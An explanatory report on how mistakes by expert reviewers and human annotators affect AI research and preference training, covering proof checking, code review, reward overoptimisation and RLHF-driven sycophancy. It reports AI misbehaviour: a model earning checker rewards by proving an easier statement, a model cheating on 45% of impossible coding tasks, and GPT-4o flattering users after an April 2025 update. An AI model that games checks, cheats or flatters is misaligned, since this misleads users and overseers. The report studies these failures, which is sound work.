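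| | Zhu and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 | 2 |
| Outputs in the main comparison | 200 | 21 |
| What the experts decided | Whether the work met each of three criteria | How good it was overall, from 1 to 7 |
| Spread in quality | 48–60% met each criterion | Group averages of 5.1 and 5.5 |
| Agreement | 0.67 (chance-corrected) | −0.15 (ICC, one expert) |

The social scientists answered more specific questions than the medical experts, who had to weigh the design, statistics, feasibility and much else in a single main score. The social scientists judged whether the available data could answer the research question, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether the text matched the calculated results. A reviewer can settle some of this by direct checks, such as comparing a number in the text with the one in the output.

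The spread in quality probably matters just as much. If half of the outputs pass, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.67 means that two judges agree about 84% of the time. If both judges passed 90% of the outputs and still agreed 84% of the time, the corrected figure would be only about 0.1. The medical outputs were all fairly similar, and the two experts' scores differed by 0.67 points on average. Their low coefficient, like that of the three psychiatrists who rated mental-health answers, is partly due to the similarity of the outputs they rated.

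Even so, this disagreement was too large for the study's purpose. Yao and colleagues tested whether a package of instructions and tools improved the outputs, and measured an improvement of 0.39 points, less than the typical gap between the experts. They work for the company behind the package, and they say the result does not confirm that it works.

The two studies differ in field, task, scale and statistic, so they can't show how much each difference affected agreement. Researchers could test this directly by having the same experts give the same outputs both an overall score and yes-or-no verdicts. Agreement also doesn't show that the experts were right, because neither study had known answers to check their judgments against.

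Zhu and colleagues used their experts to compare two ways of organising the work. When AI agents did everything, 72% of the studies had a critical fault. When fixed code handled the data and a person had to approve the question, the method and the publication, the figure was 16%. The 16% counts only faulty studies that the person didn't block, and the fully automatic arrangement had no way to block any. In the second arrangement, 35% of the studies still lacked a credible method for showing cause and effect.

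### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can avoid some of these disagreements, because a computer can check a proof. In 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said of grading long proofs for use in training, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports. A program can grade them if the author writes the definitions, the theorem and each step of the argument in code, using a language such as Lean. The program confirms that every step follows from what came before. In Lean, the word "sorry" marks a gap the author still has to fill.

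In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in a 249-page manuscript. Quartz (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean proofs contained no "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. If the checker works properly, a reader doesn't need to understand the argument to trust that the theorems in the code follow from its definitions.

Someone still has to check that the code states the intended theorem. Suppose an author wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of different prime numbers at most 2 apart, a famous unsolved problem. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 5 − 101 gives 0. If the author writes the condition as p − q ≤ 2 and forgets to rule out cases where p is smaller than q, then 5 and 101 count as a pair. The checker would accept an easy proof of this statement because every step is valid, but the proof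 wouldn't solve the original problem.

Reading a theorem and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, so the proof checker saves experts much work. It saves less in fields where the definitions fill many pages. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model translated its own August arguments into Lean. If developers rewarded a model for passing the checker and also let it write the formal statement, it could earn the reward by proving something easier. A mathematician can prevent this by settling the formal statement in advance.

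In its next and much larger release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. For the rest, readers have to check the argument itself.

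A day after releasing 722 AI-written math papers, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. These 17 papers are about 2% of the collection, but that figure is a poor guide to the true error rate because specialists had hardly begun to read the papers. OpenAI had chosen which results were significant enough to publish. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that an independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings, and that experts may need months or years to review major results.

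A formal proof also does not establish whether the result is new or worth knowing. Techno-Science points out that a proof may rest on an overly strong assumption. For example, a theorem about all curves with some rare property can be valid but apply to almost nothing. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the panel called publication the start of a process because people need time to understand the work and connect it to what they already know.

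Mathematicians have more and more such work to read. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Some of the increase may come from authors being more open about it, and only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Code review when output triples

Software companies have faced the same pressure for longer. In many teams, a colleague reads each proposed code change before it is added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. By April 2026, AI tools had written about 90% of the proposed changes.

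The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to 100 changes at the start and 310 at the end, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened to the change | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
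|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore wrote comments on more changes, but the number that no person looked at grew about ninefold. AI review tools covered much of the gap, commenting on 84% of changes by the end, up from 19%. The study did not measure how good those reviews were. A person may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the table is a better measure of how many changes people looked at than of how closely they looked.

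The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, though it should have risen if reviewers were missing more faults. Developers were also no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss code that works today and will be hard to maintain, as well as faults nobody has noticed yet. Those faults may take longer to find if fewer people read the code.

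A study by He and colleagues found that human reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written code changes, which also took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance, after adjusting for the changes' size and author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written changes get no review at all.

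AI review tools may not relieve reviewers much. A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that using AI for review makes it no longer difficult to keep up with the volume. The survey can't show whether the tools helped, because overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt them. One developer said he used an AI comment mainly to find the line it referred to, then drew his own conclusion.

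### Whether training hides errors from reviewers

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that expert review will miss more of the errors in AI-generated research than in human research. In the plan they discuss, AI agents would do the research needed to make more advanced AI systems safe. Researchers would combine the agents' results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The argument applies even if the agents do not try to sabotage the work.

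Nobody can safely test a powerful system by deploying it and watching for a catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what these imply. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning that there are no clear criteria for a good answer and human judgement is systematically flawed. An agent trained on human approval of this work learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will be concentrated among those they overlook.

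Suppose 1,000 pieces of research contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They miss 50 of the 100 errors. If training on their verdicts then cuts the obvious errors to five but leaves all 50 subtle ones, reviewers will miss 83% of the errors that remain.

The number of errors reviewers miss has fallen slightly, from 50 to about 45. Concentration alone makes review a poorer guide to quality, because reviewers find far fewer errors and may conclude that hardly any are left, but it does not make the research worse. Reviewers would miss more errors if training also created new subtle ones, or if the agents produced more research. With twice as much research of the same kind, they would miss about 91.

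Bowkis and colleagues expect several other things to make review harder. Agents may make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour as "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents may also develop arguments that people cannot follow.

Errors in different studies may also have a common cause. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong once in ten billion cases, but if they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, all ten can be wrong 10% of the time. Agents trained on the same data and against the same reward model are likely to share assumptions, and so are the people who review them.

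Later work may expose mistakes that expert checkers miss, and the audits partly support this. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified became known 18 months after its release, AI-assisted review helped find those in FrontierMath, and OpenAI corrected some of its new proofs within a day. Bowkis and colleagues agree that most fields correct themselves this way. For example, physicists eventually gave up the ether, the supposed medium for light waves. Bowkis and colleagues add that self-correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify.

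But the errors in these tests were likely to be noticed, because when a strong model keeps failing a problem, someone eventually asks whether the problem is at fault. When a system is wrongly assessed as safe, there is no similar reason to doubt the assessment until the system does something harmful. The tests were also easy to correct, because Epoch AI could publish new scores. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

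How much this matters depends on whether a dangerous error would first cause smaller, visible failures. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Developers could measure that rate because they knew the tasks were impossible. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents responded to repeated criticism mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and a review of their logs found no sign of misrepresenting results to make a paper look better. But those agents were revising a single paper, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with what a model learns over many rounds of training on human approval.

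Their paper contains no experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown. One test they propose is to have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and count how many of the errors reviewers find with AI assistance. Another is to use research projects that are finished, so the researchers know the correct conclusions, but too recent to be in a model's training data.

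## Calculations and simulations of training on noisy feedback

Audits can measure how many mistakes judges make, but not how those mistakes affect a system trained on them. Researchers therefore calculate the effect of a given error rate, or add errors to a dataset and train a model on it. In both cases they know how the labels are wrong, which nobody knows for labels from real annotators.

### Random mistakes

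Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and accidents such as misclicks then flip a fraction ε of all labels:

observed preference rate = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If 80% of clean labels favor answer A (p = 0.8) and accidents flip 20% of labels (ε = 0.2), A's observed rate is 68%. A stays ahead as long as accidents flip fewer than half of the labels, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18, so it is easier to miss by chance. As a rule of thumb, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to see the difference as clearly, which is about 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The rule works best for close comparisons. At p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the factor is nearer 3.8, because clean labels vary less when one answer is clearly better.

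Collecting more labels does not remove every effect of random mistakes, because a constant flip rate shrinks large gaps in reward more than small ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, flipping 20% of labels reduces a gap of 5 points to about 1.4 and a gap of 1 point to about 0.6. The better answer in each pair still gets the higher reward, but training maximises the average reward, which depends on the size of the gaps. Suppose detailed answers are 5 points better than short ones on a quarter of prompts and 1 point worse on the rest, and the model must use one style for all of them. Detailed answers are 0.5 points better on average, but a reward model that fits the flipped labels perfectly scores them about 0.1 points worse.

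### Majority votes

Developers can also ask several judges about each comparison and use the majority view. If the judges make mistakes independently, the majority is right this often:

| Number of judges | Each judge is right 70% of the time | Each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |

Judges who are right less than half of the time are being misled rather than guessing, for example by a false answer that sounds more expert than the true one. A majority vote favors whichever answer judges already tend to choose, so collecting more labels corrects errors from guessing but makes errors from being misled worse.

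A developer might not notice the damage, because overall accuracy can still rise. If 80% of a dataset consists of ordinary comparisons and 20% of misleading ones, using five judges instead of one raises overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, but the share of errors that come from misleading comparisons rises from a third to a half. With a very large number of judges, accuracy approaches 80% and all the remaining errors are in misleading comparisons. A reward model can learn a pattern from these errors, such as "the expert-sounding answer wins", whereas it can't learn much from errors scattered at random.

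The figures also depend on the judges being independent. Five judges who all consult the same chatbot are no more accurate than one.

### How training magnifies errors in the reward model

Over-optimisation happens because training searches for answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model overrates them. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good results.

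Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with an artificial judge. They treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. They then optimised answers against the smaller models in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As optimisation increased, the true reward first rose and then fell, roughly according to these formulas:

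best-of-n: gain in true reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in true reward = d(a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. With a larger b, the decline starts earlier.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers gives the largest gain, 1 point. Picking the best of 22,000 gives only 0.75 points, although the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Gao and colleagues devised their best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for 60,000.

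Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The penalty for drift had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings they used.

The artificial judge always chose the answer it scored higher, so its labels contained no random mistakes. Over-optimisation therefore does not require noisy labels. A reward model trained on a limited number of examples will make some errors even when the labels contain none.

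Independent, normally distributed errors would not have caused the decline either. If such errors vary as much as true quality does, each 2-point rise in the reward model's score brings a real improvement of 1 point on average, so more optimisation never makes the results worse. Since the true reward did fall, at least some of the errors must have been of another kind.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

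Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one for a simplified case in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. Leaving out constants, the limit on improvement is:

gain in true reward ∝ √(smaller of K and log M)

K is the permitted divergence from the starting model, and M is the number of comparisons. Developers should let the model drift further only as the logarithm of M grows. Additional comparisons quickly become less useful. Going from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

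Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. In one version, they added random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels. The best achievable reward still grew in the same slow way, though the formula fitted slightly less well. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root. The test shows that improvement can continue even when a third of the labels are wrong, provided the errors are independent and fall mostly on close comparisons. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

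### Rare but enormous errors

The penalty for drift is meant to keep the model away from answers that the reward model badly overrates. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly in a *heavy-tailed* one.

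Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing an answer that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. Training can raise this chance to one in a thousand, which adds about 1 point to the average score. The divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01, so the penalty for diverging is tiny. If the chance of an error falls with the cube of its size, training could add the same point through answers overrated by a million points, with a divergence of about 0.00003. If the chance falls exponentially instead, larger errors don't reduce the divergence needed, which would be about 0.02 for answers overrated by a million points.

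If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while staying close to the starting model and writing answers that are no better. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality keeps rising as the penalty for moving away from the starting model is relaxed.

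Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found that the scores appeared mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. If a model gave the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of its answers, its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points, at a divergence of 13.35. So this failure does not seem to be a pressing risk for reward models like these.

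The theorem showing that light-tailed errors are safe applies only when errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they are not. For example, if judges overrate confident answers by 1.5 points, the error is small and light-tailed, but training can still make answers more confident and less accurate.

### From a slight bias to sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias of this kind grows. They considered prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divided the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user.

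In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get the same reward and so do all corrections. Training then changes the odds of an agreeing answer as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(s × reward gap)

The reward gap is the score of an agreeing answer minus the score of a correction. The number s measures how strongly training optimizes for the reward and equals the inverse of the weight on the penalty for drift.

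Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.2 points. If the model originally agrees with the user's false belief in 20% of its answers, training has the following effect:

| Strength of optimisation (s) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
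| 20 | 93% |

More labels would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. The effect also depends on the starting model. If the model never agrees with a particular false belief, training has no agreeing answers to make more common.

Real answers differ within each group. Shapira and colleagues show that whether gentle training makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the average log-odds that annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correction, assuming the reward model can reproduce their choices. This average can be negative even if annotators usually favour agreement. For example, annotators might choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is outrageous. The average log-odds are then about −0.1, and gentle training makes the model less sycophantic. Strong training depends more on the highest-scoring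 answers, so a few very appealing but sycophantic ones can make the model more sycophantic instead.

To see whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added wrong suggestions to factual questions, or had the user question the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of prompts. With best-of-n sampling, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on those prompts as n increased, and less sycophantic on the rest.

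The experiment supports the second half of the explanation, that a biased reward changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that annotators caused the bias, because the researchers did not examine the labels behind these reward models. They cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's views, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

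Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Annotators may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. The second reason would matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so Shapira and colleagues predict, but have not tested, that such feedback produces more sycophantic models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes ways to audit datasets for a different bias, caused by the rater's state. Training could amplify this bias in much the same way.

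### Deliberately corrupted labels

Wu, whose study of choice blindness raised doubts about annotators' choices, also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

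Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers in a separate test set. Wu estimated that this gap halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the small model and 32.6% for the large one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, changed far less, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the weaker signal. For the small model, accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

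The arithmetic of random flips explains most of this, since flips shrink the gaps between scores but don't change their order. It does not fully explain the larger model's resilience. A reward model that exactly matched the label frequencies would lose at least half of its gap once 25% of the labels were wrong. The larger model's scores must therefore reflect more than these frequencies, perhaps because it trained on the data only once.

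Flipping labels also made the small model rely more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Even with half of the labels flipped, which leaves no information about which answer is better, the model still tended to rank longer answers higher. Random errors in the labels can therefore cause systematic errors in the reward model.

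Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the clearest comparisons or the closest. The next table shows the share of test pairs that the small reward model ranked differently from one trained on the original labels.

| Labels flipped | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| The clearest 30% | 23% |
| The closest 30% | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

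Reversing the labels on the closest comparisons did nearly as much damage as replacing all the labels with random ones. Wu takes this as a warning, because people's judgements are least stable on close calls. But the test reversed every close call, whereas an unsure annotator who guesses at random gets about half of them right. The test is a better model of a shared bias that decides close calls the wrong way, such as a preference for longer answers.

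The result is also surprising, because reversing a clear comparison should harm the reward model more than reversing a close one. Wu does not explain how the experiment measured closeness, so the finding needs to be repeated with a stated measure.

Wu also used the corrupted reward models for best-of-n sampling on 200 prompts and scored the chosen answers with an uncorrupted reward model. The benefit of choosing among 64 answers shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when half of the labels were wrong. Every corrupted model still gave its chosen answers higher scores as n grew. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, and it measured quality with another reward model rather than human judgments.

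### Correcting and smoothing the loss

If a developer knows the flip rate, they can build it into the formula for annotators' choices:

P(label favours A) = (1 − 2ε) × P(A preferred to B) + ε

Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.05 in the same formula. Fitting the reward model with this formula reverses the shrinkage on average. For example, with ε = 0.2, it corrects an observed rate of 68% to 80%.

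Another method changes the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the given label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

If accidents flip labels at rate ε, the average of this expression equals the loss for the unflipped labels. *Label smoothing* looks similar but has a different effect:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss for the given label + ε × loss for the opposite label

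Smoothing stops the reward model from becoming too sure of any one label, but it shrinks the gaps further instead of restoring them. For answers that careful judges prefer 80% of the time, the results are:

| Labels and method | Fitted preference for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| No flips, ordinary loss | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% flipped, ordinary loss | 68% | 0.75 |
| 20% flipped, smoothed loss | 61% | 0.44 |
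| 20% flipped, corrected loss | 80% | 1.39 |

The correction needs an accurate flip rate. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, a true preference of 80% is fitted as 90%. Developers can't infer the rate from the observed frequency for one pair, because 68% may reflect a strong preference with many accidental flips or a weaker preference with none. They can estimate it from comparisons with known answers, but only if annotators make mistakes equally often on the other comparisons.

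### A separate reliability for each annotator

Some annotators are more careful than others, so several methods reviewed by Liu and colleagues give each annotator j a separate reliability parameter, βⱼ, in the Bradley-Terry formula.

If A is 1 point better than B, an annotator with reliability β = 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Fitting the reward and each annotator's reliability together gives more weight to the first annotator, whose single answer carries as much information about the difference between A and B as about seven answers from the second.

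A single reliability score per annotator is still crude, because someone may judge computer code well and medical advice poorly. Liu and colleagues describe extensions in which reliability depends on the type of prompt or the annotator's background, but these require more data.

### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can also use these estimates to decide which comparisons to buy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator's answer provides this much information about the reward gap:

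information = βⱼ² × P × (1 − P)

P is the chance that the annotator prefers A. A given annotator's comparisons are most informative when P is near 0.5. More reliable annotators are also more informative when the two options are close. But if A is 5 points better, the more reliable annotator (β = 2) will almost certainly choose it, so their answer reveals very little about the size of the gap. The less reliable annotator (β = 0.5) sometimes chooses wrongly, and because the frequency of those mistakes depends on the size of the gap, their answer provides almost 100 times as much information about it.

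The calculation assumes that annotators err less often as the gap grows. Many of these methods also assume that a person is equally reliable on every topic, although Liu and colleagues describe one that lets reliability vary and chooses the comparison and the annotator together. A method that selects uncertain comparisons will also spend more of the budget on close calls, where people are least consistent.

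### Weighting by reliability and agreement

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combined several of these ideas in a method they call RGPO. It works with datasets in which several people have judged each pair:

1. For each annotator, estimate the probability of every possible label (A, B or a tie) given the true preference.
2. Use these probabilities to calculate the most likely true preference for each pair, then use those preferences to improve the estimates for annotators. Repeat until the results settle.
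3. Discard the pairs that look like ties.
4. Train on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

In the second step, one good annotator can outvote two weak ones. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand and ties are impossible, then:

P(B is better) = (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8

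The weight in the last step comes from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when annotators agree completely and 1 when they split evenly:

weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − entropy) / λ) + 1)

The parameter λ controls how much agreement among annotators affects a pair's weight. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a three-to-two vote gets 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so disputed pairs still influence training considerably unless the method discards them.

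Huang and colleagues trained two language models on two datasets, using three methods of learning from comparisons. RGPO raised a Llama model's win rate on one benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6% when used with direct preference optimisation on the larger pool of annotators. The improvements were biggest for a method called SimPO, while most other results improved slightly and a few got worse. Both benchmarks use AI judges, so the gains don't show that people prefer the resulting answers.

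Most of the benefit seems to have come from the estimated preferences and the discarded ties rather than the weights. Without the weights, the Llama model still reached 45.4%. Pairs treated as ties rose from about 12% to about 30% in both datasets. Removing the pairs annotators felt least confident about gave 45.2%, roughly half of RGPO's improvement, without estimating anyone's reliability.

One dataset did not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the data instead. They acknowledge that this may make the reliability estimates less accurate.

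### One shared mistake, several remedies

All these remedies use agreement among annotators, or an assumed error rate, in place of knowing who is right. Suppose five annotators judge the same comparisons. In 70% of the comparisons, all five choose the better answer. In the other 30%, the worse answer sounds more confident, and four annotators choose it while the fifth checks the facts and chooses the better one.

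The better answer gets 20% of the votes in those difficult cases. A corrected loss that assumes a flip rate of 10% treats some of these votes as accidental and lowers the estimated share to 12.5%, which makes the error larger. If each annotator has a separate reliability parameter, the four who always agree get the highest values. A developer who then asks only the annotators rated most reliable will stop asking the fifth.

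RGPO would rate the four annotators as perfect and the fifth as right only 70% of the time, because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently once the true preference is fixed. Under that assumption, four people who each err 30% of the time would all be wrong together in less than 1% of comparisons, not 30%, so one unreliable dissenter fits the data much better. In the difficult cases, the fifth annotator's objection lowers the weight of the wrong label by only about 20% compared with a unanimous vote.

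Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that each comparison has one true preference, which they treat as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. This assumption is reasonable when annotators differ mainly in how careful they are, but not when they want different things.

Developers can also train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models' scores for it differ widely. This protects against errors particular to one model. But if all the models learned from the same votes, they will all give confident answers higher scores.

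Finding a shared mistake requires information from outside the votes. If a fact-checker established the right answer to 200 of the comparisons, the developer would discover that the fifth annotator was always right and the others were right only 70% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' remedy for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief, also requires outside information. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 points would exactly cancel the bias, but somebody has to know that the belief is false and something has to detect that an answer agrees with it. The detector can also make mistakes, which training may exploit.

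### How human errors differ from simulated ones

When a program flips labels at random, each flip is independent of the answers and of every other flip. People make more mistakes in close comparisons, and their mistakes often share a cause, such as length or confidence. Noise generated from the Bradley-Terry formula, as in Aouad and colleagues' test, also produces more mistakes in close comparisons, but those mistakes are still independent of each other.

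The judges in most of these simulations also can't be fooled, because their scores define the truth. But human error rates can change as the model learns. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people accepted more wrong answers after the model's training than before. A simulation with a fixed error rate omits this change, so it can underestimate the harm from further training.

There is also no reliable way to place real datasets on Wu's scale of corruption. Participants in the choice blindness study agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If the two sets of labels were equally reliable and their errors were independent, about a third of each set would be wrong, far above the level at which the small reward model lost half of its signal. But differences in taste could produce the same figure, in which case many of the labels would not be mistakes.

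## What happened in products trained on user approval

When a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, the judges are often the people the answers are about. A user clicks thumbs up on advice about their own job, health or marriage. Unlike annotators, users have a personal stake in the answer and no labelling instructions. They also rate it on the spot, before they can know how the advice will turn out. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and open a café, for example, may rate an encouraging answer highly that evening.

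A thumbs-up shows that one answer pleased someone, but not whether another answer to the same question would have pleased them more. Developers therefore can't apply the Bradley-Terry formula directly to thumbs-up ratings, as they can to comparisons between answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI wrote in a later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

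OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and brought in newer data.

Adding a reward signal can change which answer gets the higher reward, even if the existing signals stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the existing signals but 2 points lower on user ratings. The honest answer leads by 0.4 points if user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if they make up 40%.

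Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the update. In such user trials it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other signals. It had just added the same kind of data to the training, so if users reward flattery, a flattering model will also do well in the trial.

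By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI could establish from its own records what it had changed, what its tests had covered and what its testers had said, but it is less certain about the cause. In its first account, it said without qualification that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, published a few days later, it gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have played a part, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI believes user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

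To find out how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one of the changes. Neither account reports such a test, or how much weight the new signal had. Memory is another plausible explanation. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Stronger evidence came later from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a Meta study that placed a matching user profile directly before the user's message and left everything else unchanged. Across 14 models, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points without any further training.

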